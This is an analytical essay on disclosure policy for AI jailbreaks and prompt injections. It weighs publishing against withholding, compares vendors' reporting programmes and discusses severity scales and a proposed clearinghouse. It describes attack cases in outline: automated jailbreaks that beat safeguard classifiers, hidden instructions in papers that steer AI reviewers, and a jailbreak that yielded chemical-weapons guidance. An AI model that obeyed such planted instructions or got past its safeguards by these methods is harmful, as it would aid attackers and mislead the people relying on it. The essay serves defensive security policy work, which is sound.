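Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that gives AI new abilities, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in a product, which makes it more like a software vulnerability. The vendor of a hosted model can also impose a fix centrally, which counts in favour of publishing under their framework. But the framework counts against publishing when a weakness is part of a system's foundations, and jailbreaks are closer to that than to a flaw that a superficial change could remove.

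Later writers have mostly qualified the conclusion. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) accepts it as a general tendency for open models, but stresses that too many factors affect the balance for anyone to predict it reliably. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side has the advantage is useful, since the goal is to move the balance towards defence either way. The same reasoning applies to someone who finds a new jailbreak, who can't change whether AI favours attackers but can choose between releasing a prompt, a description or a set of test results. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing such options.

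### Attackers have the technique, or soon will

This is largely true of ordinary jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which defends the release of JailbreakBench's prompts, notes that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is already public. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of one well-known jailbreak, says that jailbreaking communities share their prompts freely, while people outside those communities have hardly studied them. Withholding the code but publishing the method may not help for long, because the system described in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published jailbreak papers into runnable attacks.

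Software security is moving in the same direction. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda recalls telling new colleagues on the Go programming language's security team that they owed something to researchers who reported flaws in confidence, but he no longer thinks so. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec's summary of his argument, AI models find flaws about as well as most researchers, and anyone can run them. Keeping a flaw private therefore gives the vendor less time to fix it than it used to.

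The premise wrongly treats attackers as one group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds on Shevlane and Dafoe with a model of when to release a powerful AI system. In this model, withholding the system delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. If a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). An immediate release would have added the same fraction of the system's full value for the group by then.

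Commey's illustrative baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release would have added about 39% of the full value for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders, and nearly 100% for opportunists, who would never find a substitute themselves. Release can therefore be a mistake even when it helps defenders more than it helps skilled attackers.

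Opportunists matter even more with jailbreaks, because using one can be as easy as pasting text. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) argues for publishing on the grounds that anyone who can write a prompt can carry out its attack, so concealing the method would provide little security. But withholding does the most good when an attack is easy to use and hard to think of, since many people could copy it and few would discover it. *ADVERSA* (2026) says the general strategies were so well known that there was no need to notify the vendors, but it withholds the exact prompts because they would help attackers without adding much for researchers.

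How quickly attackers could find their own jailbreak also depends on the model. FAR.AI tested four models to estimate what a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for under about $14,000, while one for the weakest model cost less than a hundredth of that. Publishing a jailbreak prompt therefore gives attackers little help on the weakest model, where they could cheaply find their own, but it could be very valuable to them on the strongest.

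Specialists have jailbroken even the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). But specialists can still have a long head start over other attackers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announced an automated attack that had beaten safeguard classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the institute withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method. A researcher at a leading company, with help from the institute and expertise that most criminals would lack, then needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

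Attackers who use prompt injections can also be less capable than the argument assumes. Some scientists have hidden instructions in their papers so that an AI system reviewing them would give a favourable verdict. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested hidden prompts that other people had found or described, and concluded that they would have had a negligible effect. The prompts written for the study did manipulate the reviews. Publishing a working prompt could therefore have helped cheats who already knew the idea but didn't have a wording that worked.

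### Publication shortens exposure

The evidence that disclosure makes software vendors act faster does not cover working exploits, and AI vendors have sometimes acted quickly without any publication. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within weeks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that the AISI's researchers told the two companies about their attack at least six weeks before publishing, and that by publication both had reproduced it and were working on countermeasures.

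A government was involved in both cases, and finders with less influence may wait much longer. One team emailed Anthropic's user-safety address about its findings, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful feedback. The team then wrote to individual safety researchers at addresses it had found on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. It is still withholding its findings to give the companies time. Publishing them might well have produced a faster response.

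Still, a faster fix doesn't guarantee less harm, because publishing an exploit can also increase the number of people attacking each day until the fix. Publication reduces harm only if the shorter wait outweighs the increase in attackers.

Publicly reporting a prompt injection has a benefit that does not depend on putting pressure on the vendor. Many businesses run their own AI assistants, and a finder cannot identify and contact them all. A public advisory reaches them, so they can start limiting what their assistants may do before the vendor finishes its repair. The advisory does not need to include a working attack for them to do this.

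### Defenders need the working artifact

A private report gives the vendor the prompt, so this premise concerns everyone else. Supporters of JailbreakBench argue that training on jailbreak prompts is a promising way to make models more robust, and small developers may have no collection of their own. Some research also depends on a jailbreak's exact wording. *Blind Compliance* compares the language of a jailbreak with that of abusive relationships, and it treats reproducing the text as necessary to the argument.

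But outsiders can learn a lot about a model's weaknesses without seeing the attacks. MLCommons, a body that develops standard tests for AI, runs a jailbreak benchmark and keeps its attack prompts private. It says this follows "cybersecurity norms", although Metasploit's maintainers do nearly the reverse. Buyers can similarly use FAR.AI's leaderboard to see which models are easiest to break.

Others have tried to publish only the useful part. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) includes a library of prompt templates with the harmful requests removed. If a template works for many requests, an attacker can easily put a harmful one back in.

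The premise is stronger for prompt injections. Whether an injection can steal anything depends on the tools and permissions each business has given its assistant, and the vendor can't test every combination, so a business needs a working example to learn whether its own setup is safe. Even an example with a harmless instruction helps attackers, so a test service that keeps its prompts private, like 0DIN's, may be better than publishing one. However, the smallest businesses may never hear of it.

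### The fix closes the hole

Shevlane and Dafoe said that software patches "fully resolve the vulnerability". This is often true, but PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes an exception. Luke Jahnke, a security researcher, had combined several existing pieces of code into an attack on programs written in Ruby. Maintainers changed enough of the pieces to break that attack, but Jahnke built a new one from the pieces they hadn't changed.

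Some flaws cannot be patched. In June 2026 Paradigm Shift, a company in Barcelona that sells hacking tools to governments, published an exploit for iPhones with chips from 2018 and 2019. The faulty code is written permanently into the chip. Sizov (2026), in *Новий невиправний недолік у чіпах Apple відкриває шлях до джейлбрейка iPhone*, reported that an attacker needs physical access to the phone and that the company advised owners to move to newer hardware. About five weeks after the exploit was published, Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reported that a judge had ordered it taken offline in a lawsuit over trade secrets. By then, anyone interested had had time to copy it.

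Fixes for jailbreaks are usually partial. MLCommons says that developers can reduce jailbreaks but cannot prevent them entirely. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, from the security company F5, cites a study in which one of the best safeguard models on public tests recognised about 91% of the attacks in those tests, but only 33.8% of attacks that were new to it. In its own tests, F5 also found that models did much better on public collections of attacks than on new variations. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its Fable 5 classifier applies to the technique in the report it had received. UK AISI describes its own attack as a general method that a vendor can't fix with a single patch, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

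For prompt injections, whether the case for publishing holds depends on the fix. Blocking the route an injection would use to send out stolen data works however the injection is worded, but a classifier that looks for injected instructions can miss new wordings, as with jailbreaks.

#### What a partial fix does to the argument

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that attackers make *a* attempts a day, each causing harm *h*, until the vendor fixes the flaw after *T* days. Afterwards a share *r* of the attempts still works. Over a period of *L* days, the total harm is

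*H* = *h*[*aT* + *ra*(*L* − *T*)]

The first term in the brackets counts attacks before the fix, and the second counts those that succeed afterwards. Every number in the table is invented, with *h* = 1 and *L* = 365.

| | Publish at once | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per day, *a* | 10 | 2 |
| Days to the fix, *T* | 10 | 60 |
| Total harm if the fix is complete (*r* = 0) | 100 | 120 |
| Total harm if 1% of attacks still work (*r* = 0.01) | 135.5 | 126.1 |
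| Total harm if 5% of attacks still work (*r* = 0.05) | 277.5 | 150.5 |

If the fix is complete, publishing is better, because the vendor repairs the flaw six times as fast, which outweighs five times as many attacks a day. If 5% of attacks still work after the fix, publishing is much worse, because the larger number of attackers keeps trying for the rest of the year. If *r* is the share of attacks that still work, publishing and withholding lead to the same number of successful attacks when 100 + 3,550*r* = 120 + 610*r*, which gives an *r* of about 0.7%. A classifier that stops "over 99%" of attempts lets through less than 1%, which could be above or below 0.7%.

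Waiting for the fix before publishing, the usual compromise in software, hardly helps in this example. Two attacks a day for the 60 days before the fix cause 120 units of harm. If ten people a day then try the published prompt and 5% succeed, they add 152.5 units over the rest of the year. The total is 272.5 units, compared with 277.5 for publishing at once.

#### What the model leaves out

Some attacks on ordinary software also keep working after a patch is released, because owners are slow to install it. If an average of 40% of attacks still worked over the rest of the year, publishing at once would lead to 1,520 successful attacks and withholding to 364, so by this calculation Metasploit's practice seems even more harmful than publishing jailbreaks. But if attackers can rebuild the exploit from the patch and would make ten attacks a day anyway, a module released after the patch adds no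 harm. The vendor of a hosted model doesn't release its new classifier for attackers to analyze, so keeping the prompt secret can remain useful for longer. A software owner can also end their own exposure by installing the patch.

The model also keeps *a* and *r* constant. Attackers look for variants, and a public prompt gives more of them a starting point, so publication may raise *r*. But people also lose interest in old jailbreaks. If attacks on the published flaw fell from ten a day to two once the vendor had fixed it, the model's total for publishing with *r* = 0.05 would be 135.5, lower than for withholding. A modest change in assumptions can therefore reverse the result, and nobody outside the vendors has the data to tell which assumptions are right.

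The model also counts harm from only one product and leaves out other vendors, who can use a published prompt to repair their own, so it favours withholding more than it should. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' AI models and the finder can reach only two of the companies, publication might protect users of the other three. It might also expose those users if the companies do not react.

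Finally, the model adds up harms as if they were all alike. One successful chemical weapons attack is far worse than a thousand rude answers, and the few attackers who want such weapons may behave differently from the many who want to amuse themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks. A group that teaches jailbreaking can presumably find some prompts on its own, so withholding one would not stop it. But if a jailbreak reveals how to make chemical weapons, even a small chance that publishing it would help such a group could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Commey's model counts irreversible losses separately, and each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions.

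### Those harmed can protect themselves once told

This premise fails most clearly for jailbreaks, because the eventual victims have no setting they can change to protect themselves. If the danger is hacking, potential victims can at least update their computers, but they should do that anyway, and they can't learn from the prompt which machine an attacker will choose. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar point about fake text. Telling people to decide for themselves doesn't empower them if the problem has no good solution.

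Supporters of publication can reply that people also protect themselves collectively. Companies can choose safer vendors, voters can ask for regulation, and governments can intervene directly, as the American government did with Fable 5. For all of this, the public needs to know that a model is easy to break, but it doesn't need the prompt. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted on a report that Amazon's researchers had not published.

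People who use AI assistants are in a much better position, since they can limit what the assistant may read and send. They need to know which product and feature are affected, and how to tell whether an attack has already happened. However, an employee may have no control over the assistant their company provides, and messages stolen in an attack may belong to people who have never used the assistant.

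### What secrecy costs

The general case for openness goes back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain safe even if the enemy captured it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how this became a principle of computer security. They concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack, and someone else may find it. They also argue that publishing attacks teaches other designers what to avoid.

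The US cybersecurity agency CISA, as quoted in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), described a general consensus that releasing security tools openly helps defenders more than it helps adversaries, who will often get the tools anyway. That supports publishing test programs such as garak, but it is a weaker argument for publishing a new prompt that attackers do not have.

Hall and colleagues describe a widely held view among security researchers that disclosure should happen in stages and eventually include the public. They do not ask for everything to be public at once. For AI, they are more worried that vendors' terms of use discourage people from looking for flaws.

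The best practical argument against secrecy is that vendors ignore private reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In the harm model, a vendor that never acts on a private report leaves the flaw open for all 365 days. Withholding then results in a harm of 730, compared with 277.5 for publishing at once with *r* = 0.05.

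A finder can avoid most of that by setting a deadline. Suppose the finder publishes only if the vendor has done nothing after 60 days, and the vendor then fixes the flaw within ten days. The total is 367.5 when the vendor ignores the report and 150.5 when it does not. With these invented numbers, reporting privately with a deadline is better on average than publishing at once unless vendors ignore more than about 59% of reports. However, a deadline only works as a threat if the finder is willing to publish, and a responsible finder may not be willing to publish a jailbreak that gives access to weapons information.

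Outsiders also can't check a fix without the prompt. Kuszmar could report that Inception still worked on Claude because he had the original prompts. Anyone without them has to trust either the vendor, which benefits from calling the problem solved, or the finder, who gets more attention if it isn't.

Sharing prompts privately with researchers helps, but it tends to favour people with connections. ADVERSA offers the full prompts on request, but some of the withheld test descriptions only to "verified AI safety researchers". A student, or a researcher in a country with no AI safety institute, may find it hard to qualify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people they knew inside AI companies to get attention for their findings, which most researchers can't do.

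Keeping a flaw secret also takes work. Open Source Security (2026) estimates from its writer's experience, without data, that handling a software flaw under embargo takes at least ten times as much effort as an ordinary bug report, and suggests treating less serious flaws as ordinary bugs. The same could apply to a jailbreak that produces only swearing or widely available information. Keeping it secret would take time that the vendor's staff could spend on dangerous flaws, and publishing it would let anyone check whether the vendor had fixed it.

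## Where can an AI flaw be reported, and who judges how serious it is?

If finders should keep dangerous jailbreaks private and publish trivial ones, someone has to receive the reports and judge how dangerous each jailbreak is. In late 2026, the vendor usually does both. Some vendors forbid finders to publish, others set no terms, and few offer anything like Rapid7's arrangement, in which the vendor gets a private report and knows roughly when the details will be published.

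### How many vendors take reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025, later at USENIX Security 2026), Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for each company's policy.

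They found that 40% of the companies pay for reports of flaws, 16% accept them without paying, and 8% give only a contact address. The other 36% have no public channel. Only 18% mention AI flaws in their policies. Companies that build models do best, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and 8% lacking a public channel. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% have no public channel.

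For the 48 companies that mention AI flaws, the researchers also recorded which kinds each policy accepts or excludes.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues found that only 3 of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them (27%), so about 1% of all 264 companies explicitly invite such reports. More companies would probably act on one, because a company may accept a flaw its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has no AI terms in its policy, but it fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code and published an advisory about it. The researchers also couldn't examine ten programmes open only to invited researchers.

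The researchers sort the companies into three groups: 17% clarify how to report AI flaws, 44% accept reports but don't mention AI, and 39% reject AI reports or have no channel. Companies in the first group may still reject jailbreaks. Google does, on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent fully. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI argued that model safety issues are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

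Google's first reason fairly describes the immediate victim but leaves out the people an attacker might harm with the answer. OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, which blocked a reported technique within weeks without changing the model. However, the policies in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since opened a new reporting route.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

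Anthropic's rules on publication depend on the subject of the jailbreak. In mid-2026 it launched a programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks through HackerOne, a website that handles reports of flaws for many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as unusually open. Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. The finder may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other vendors whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

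Anthropic and OpenAI both run paid bounties for flaws involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with much stricter terms. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement sets an end date for confidentiality.

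Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced one of these bounties, which asked researchers to find universal jailbreaks in unreleased safeguard classifiers so that the company could fix the classifiers before release. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a participant may not be free to warn a second vendor about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that anyone who signed would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected the report.

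Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not because hacking is less dangerous. Another possible reason is that instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the vendor has fixed the jailbreak that produced them, so a vendor can justify keeping those instructions secret permanently. That doesn't justify forbidding a researcher to say that the jailbreak existed or how long the fix took.

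Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty, also on HackerOne, covers its software and excludes jailbreaks. Under the May 2026 terms, Anthropic asks people who find a jailbreak to email it to an address for model flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address, for user safety. Mindgard and another research team wrote to the user safety address in spring 2026, and neither got a useful answer. The two addresses may lead to the same people, but someone who finds a jailbreak can't tell which one to use.

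In both documents, Anthropic asks researchers to say nothing about a flaw until it gives them written permission. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but sets no deadline for deciding on permission. For flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released. Those flaws are mostly ordinary software bugs, which are easier to fix completely than a jailbreak. Even so, Anthropic could commit to a date for publishing a general description of a jailbreak without committing to release the prompt.

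### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them, sending violations of its content rules elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives Google offers for reporting jailbreaks. One is a thumbs-down button under each answer, with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Users get no receipt and have no room to explain the method. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither would help much with a universal jailbreak, because Google's staff would need the technique, not just one bad answer.

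SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety address. When Barton-Cooper reported his chemical weapons jailbreak there, he got only an automated reply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, gave SpaceXAI a D− for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+. The grade covers more than how a company handles reports, so it only weakly supports the complaint.

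Microsoft has changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other company in the study by Piao and colleagues, and it publishes a table for rating their severity. The study places it among the nine companies that support AI reports most actively. Google and Anthropic are also in that group, so being in it doesn't show that Microsoft will treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability. Microsoft's record on prompt injection is clearer, because it issued an advisory on EchoLeak the same day the finders published their account.

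| Route | What it takes | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks, from accepted participants | Only with Anthropic's express consent |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Jailbreaks, from accepted participants | No date; the agreement covers all findings |
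| Anthropic's ordinary bounty | Software flaws; jailbreaks go to an email address | After written confirmation |
| Microsoft | AI flaws, under its own severity table | With EchoLeak, on the day of the advisory |
| Google and Meta | Some AI flaws, but not jailbreaks | No agreed terms for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Software flaws; model issues go to an email address | No agreed terms for jailbreaks |

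A finder who signs no agreement remains free to publish, so vendors without a jailbreak programme have the least control over what the finder does next. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Several of these programmes depend on how serious a jailbreak is, and until recently each vendor judged that by its own, often unpublished, rules. After the American government suspended Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak, Anthropic proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing and published it at the start of July 2026.

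The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
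| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

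The grader scores capability gain first. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing that existing tools don't, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The grader can't lower this level but might raise it because one score is serious enough by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known flaw.

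Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of computers and scored high on capability gain. A jailbreak that produces the same output today rates CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

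The example shows that the scale measures what a jailbreak adds at the time of grading. That is sensible for a vendor deciding which reported flaw to fix first, but a score can fall without any repair because other models have caught up. If several vendors release models that can find dangerous flaws, each new jailbreak will add less to what attackers already have and will score lower, even though the total danger is greater than before.

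The capability gain score therefore depends on the choice of comparison, and two people could score the same jailbreak differently while both following the rules correctly. Someone who accepts Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models would have to give the Amazon researchers' jailbreak a capability gain at or near zero, while someone who thinks the technique could have found harder flaws on other targets would score it higher.

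#### How publication changes the score

Publishing a jailbreak raises its severity on this scale. Its discoverability score is zero while a trusted finder keeps the technique confidential, and rises to the maximum once it's on the internet, although the prompt is the same. Since the grader adds the four scores, the overall level may rise too.

A vendor's score for a private report therefore doesn't measure how serious the jailbreak would be after publication. To find that out, someone has to recalculate the score with discoverability set to its maximum. The rule on capability gain still applies first, so a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability stays at CJS-0 even when everyone has it.

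The same axis creates an incentive to use confidentiality agreements, because a jailbreak scores lower if it is kept secret. This is partly right, since fewer attackers have the technique. But scoring it lower assumes that nobody else will find it, which is doubtful when people can build universal jailbreaks from simple public techniques. The draft partly allows for this by giving full marks to a technique that is very easy to find, but only if the grader recognises that it is.

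#### Other weaknesses of the scale

Adding scores lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak with a small capability gain could reach a fairly high level because it is broad, easy to use and well known. Graders can't correct this because they may only raise the final level. Anthropic seems to have worried more about underrating a jailbreak than overrating one, which is understandable after it argued with the government over whether it had underrated one.

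None of the four axes measures whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, though Rapid7 considers such use the most urgent reason to publish. A grader could raise the level if attackers are using it, but doesn't have to.

The scale also covers only hacking. Jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons are at least as worrying, but there is no scale for them that several vendors have agreed on.

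A common scale won't end disagreements. Software security has had one for two decades in CVSS, which scores flaws out of 10, yet Microsoft and the American government's database gave EchoLeak different scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. Companies adopted them partly because a severity score alone was a poor guide to what to fix first.

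### Who does the grading

Anthropic's draft gives everyone the same questions, but a vendor can still answer them about its own model. Gleave's experience at FAR.AI suggests that outside expertise does little to change this. He and Barton-Cooper say the companies dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on a finding.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. A shared system would make it harder for one vendor to call a jailbreak critical while another calls it trivial, but it wouldn't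 make the grader independent.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The vendor could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the case in published statistics. These appeals would be expensive. To measure capability gain, the expert would need the working prompt, access to the model, other models to compare it with, and enough knowledge of hacking or biology to judge the answers. Appeals would make most sense for the few jailbreaks where a high rating would change what the vendor does.

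### Routes that do not depend on the vendor

CERT/CC is the oldest alternative to reporting a flaw to the vendor. It accepts reports about any company's product and lets the finder stay anonymous. It publishes on its own schedule, so a vendor can't keep a report quiet indefinitely by ignoring it. But as the Inception case showed, it can't make vendors explain what they have fixed.

Many AI researchers don't know that CERT/CC takes reports of AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the systems allow the finder to publish, eight coordinate with other organisations, and three accept anonymous reports. The 12 systems' forms have between 7 and 53 fields. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may have to fill in a different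 form for each, so some report to only one company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

The permission to publish is less useful for jailbreaks than you might expect from that count. Anthropic's HackerOne form is one of the nine, but its ordinary bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks.

#### FLARE-AI

Longpre's team built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form, to reduce the work of reporting. A finder describes a flaw once and chooses who should receive the report from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The finder first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory.

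The program then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and sends it on. The finder can instead download the report and handle everything personally. The program keeps a copy only if the finder asks it to send one somewhere, which avoids creating a central store of working attacks that somebody could steal.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, doesn't publish reports, grade them or set deadlines. Reports sent to CERT/CC follow its process and deadline, while those sent only to a vendor follow that vendor's terms. The team tested early versions with security researchers who entered real flaws, and used their comments to improve the form. It has not yet measured whether vendors fix flaws sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool a concrete first step, but note that it depends on companies choosing to respond.

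#### Sharing between vendors

The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a way to warn one another. Its *Publications* page dates the information-sharing agreement to March 2025 and a progress report to February 2026. In principle, someone who finds a jailbreak could report it to one member and protect the other members' users as well.

The arrangement is for member companies, so vendors outside the Forum and the many businesses that run open-weight models get no warning through it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. Without such figures, a finder can't safely assume that a report to one company will reach the other members.

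### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal, published in August 2026, would have an independent organisation take over most of this work. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already called for a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports to everyone affected. The organisation Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also grade jailbreaks and pay for them.

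A finder could submit a jailbreak to the clearinghouse at any time of year, after proving their identity. Specialists would grade its severity using criteria that all the leading vendors had helped write. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. It would also help vendors share data for training classifiers. After the embargo, the finder could publish and receive credit and a bounty from a fund the vendors pay into. The clearinghouse would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were, and how long each vendor took to fix them.

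They also want narrower confidentiality agreements. The full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but the finder could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected vendors immediately.

The proposal's most serious difficulty is security. FLARE-AI can avoid storing reports, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks has to hold working prompts, including some that give access to weapons information. A thief who broke in would get all of them. Telling all the vendors at once adds to the risk, because a leak at any one of them would expose the jailbreak.

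If vendors fund the clearinghouse, it may hesitate to embarrass them. Public funding would reduce that dependence, but a government that receives jailbreaks that enable hacking, even for defense, may also have agencies that want to use them. The identity checks would keep out some criminals, but also some honest researchers who prefer to report anonymously, as CERT/CC allows them to do.

A clearinghouse would also have limited power over a vendor that did nothing, because it couldn't credibly threaten to publish a prompt that produces weapons instructions. Publishing vendors' response times might work better. Customers and regulators would learn something useful from a table showing that one company took five times as long as its competitors, and the table wouldn't help attackers.

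Vendors may have a legal reason not to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid recording its models' risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. An independent file with the date of every report would be such a record. It would discourage vendors from joining voluntarily, but it would also make ignoring a report legally riskier for those that had joined.

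Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, might benefit from the plan because it already does the kind of testing that a clearinghouse would need. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and CERT/CC has shown for decades that an independent coordinator can work. The part of the plan most like CERT/CC's work, passing a report to all affected vendors with a deadline, also has the fewest objections. The grading and the bounties could come later.

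The US executive order of 2 June 2026 also provides for a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing two months later, don't mention it as a route for reporting jailbreaks. They name only FLARE-AI as an early step towards the institution they want.

### What protects a researcher who reports in good faith

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually breaks the vendor's terms of use, because the researcher has to ask for forbidden answers. The researcher's main protection is a safe harbour, a promise by the vendor not to take legal action against people who follow its disclosure policy. In Piao's study, 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other policies.

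Anthropic's safe harbour, like most, has conditions. The researcher must avoid harming systems or other users, exploit the flaw no more than necessary to prove it, and obey the law. Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. The promise covers only Anthropic's own actions, so it can't stop a prosecutor, or another company whose service the researcher used, from taking legal action.

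Anthropic's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. It protects research that follows the company's policy, and the policy excludes jailbreaks from its scope while inviting people to email them. Anthropic would look foolish if it sued someone for emailing one, but a cautious researcher or a university's lawyers might want a firmer assurance. Longpre and Appel say that independent testing of AI lacks legal protection, and their group has drafted wording that vendors could adopt.

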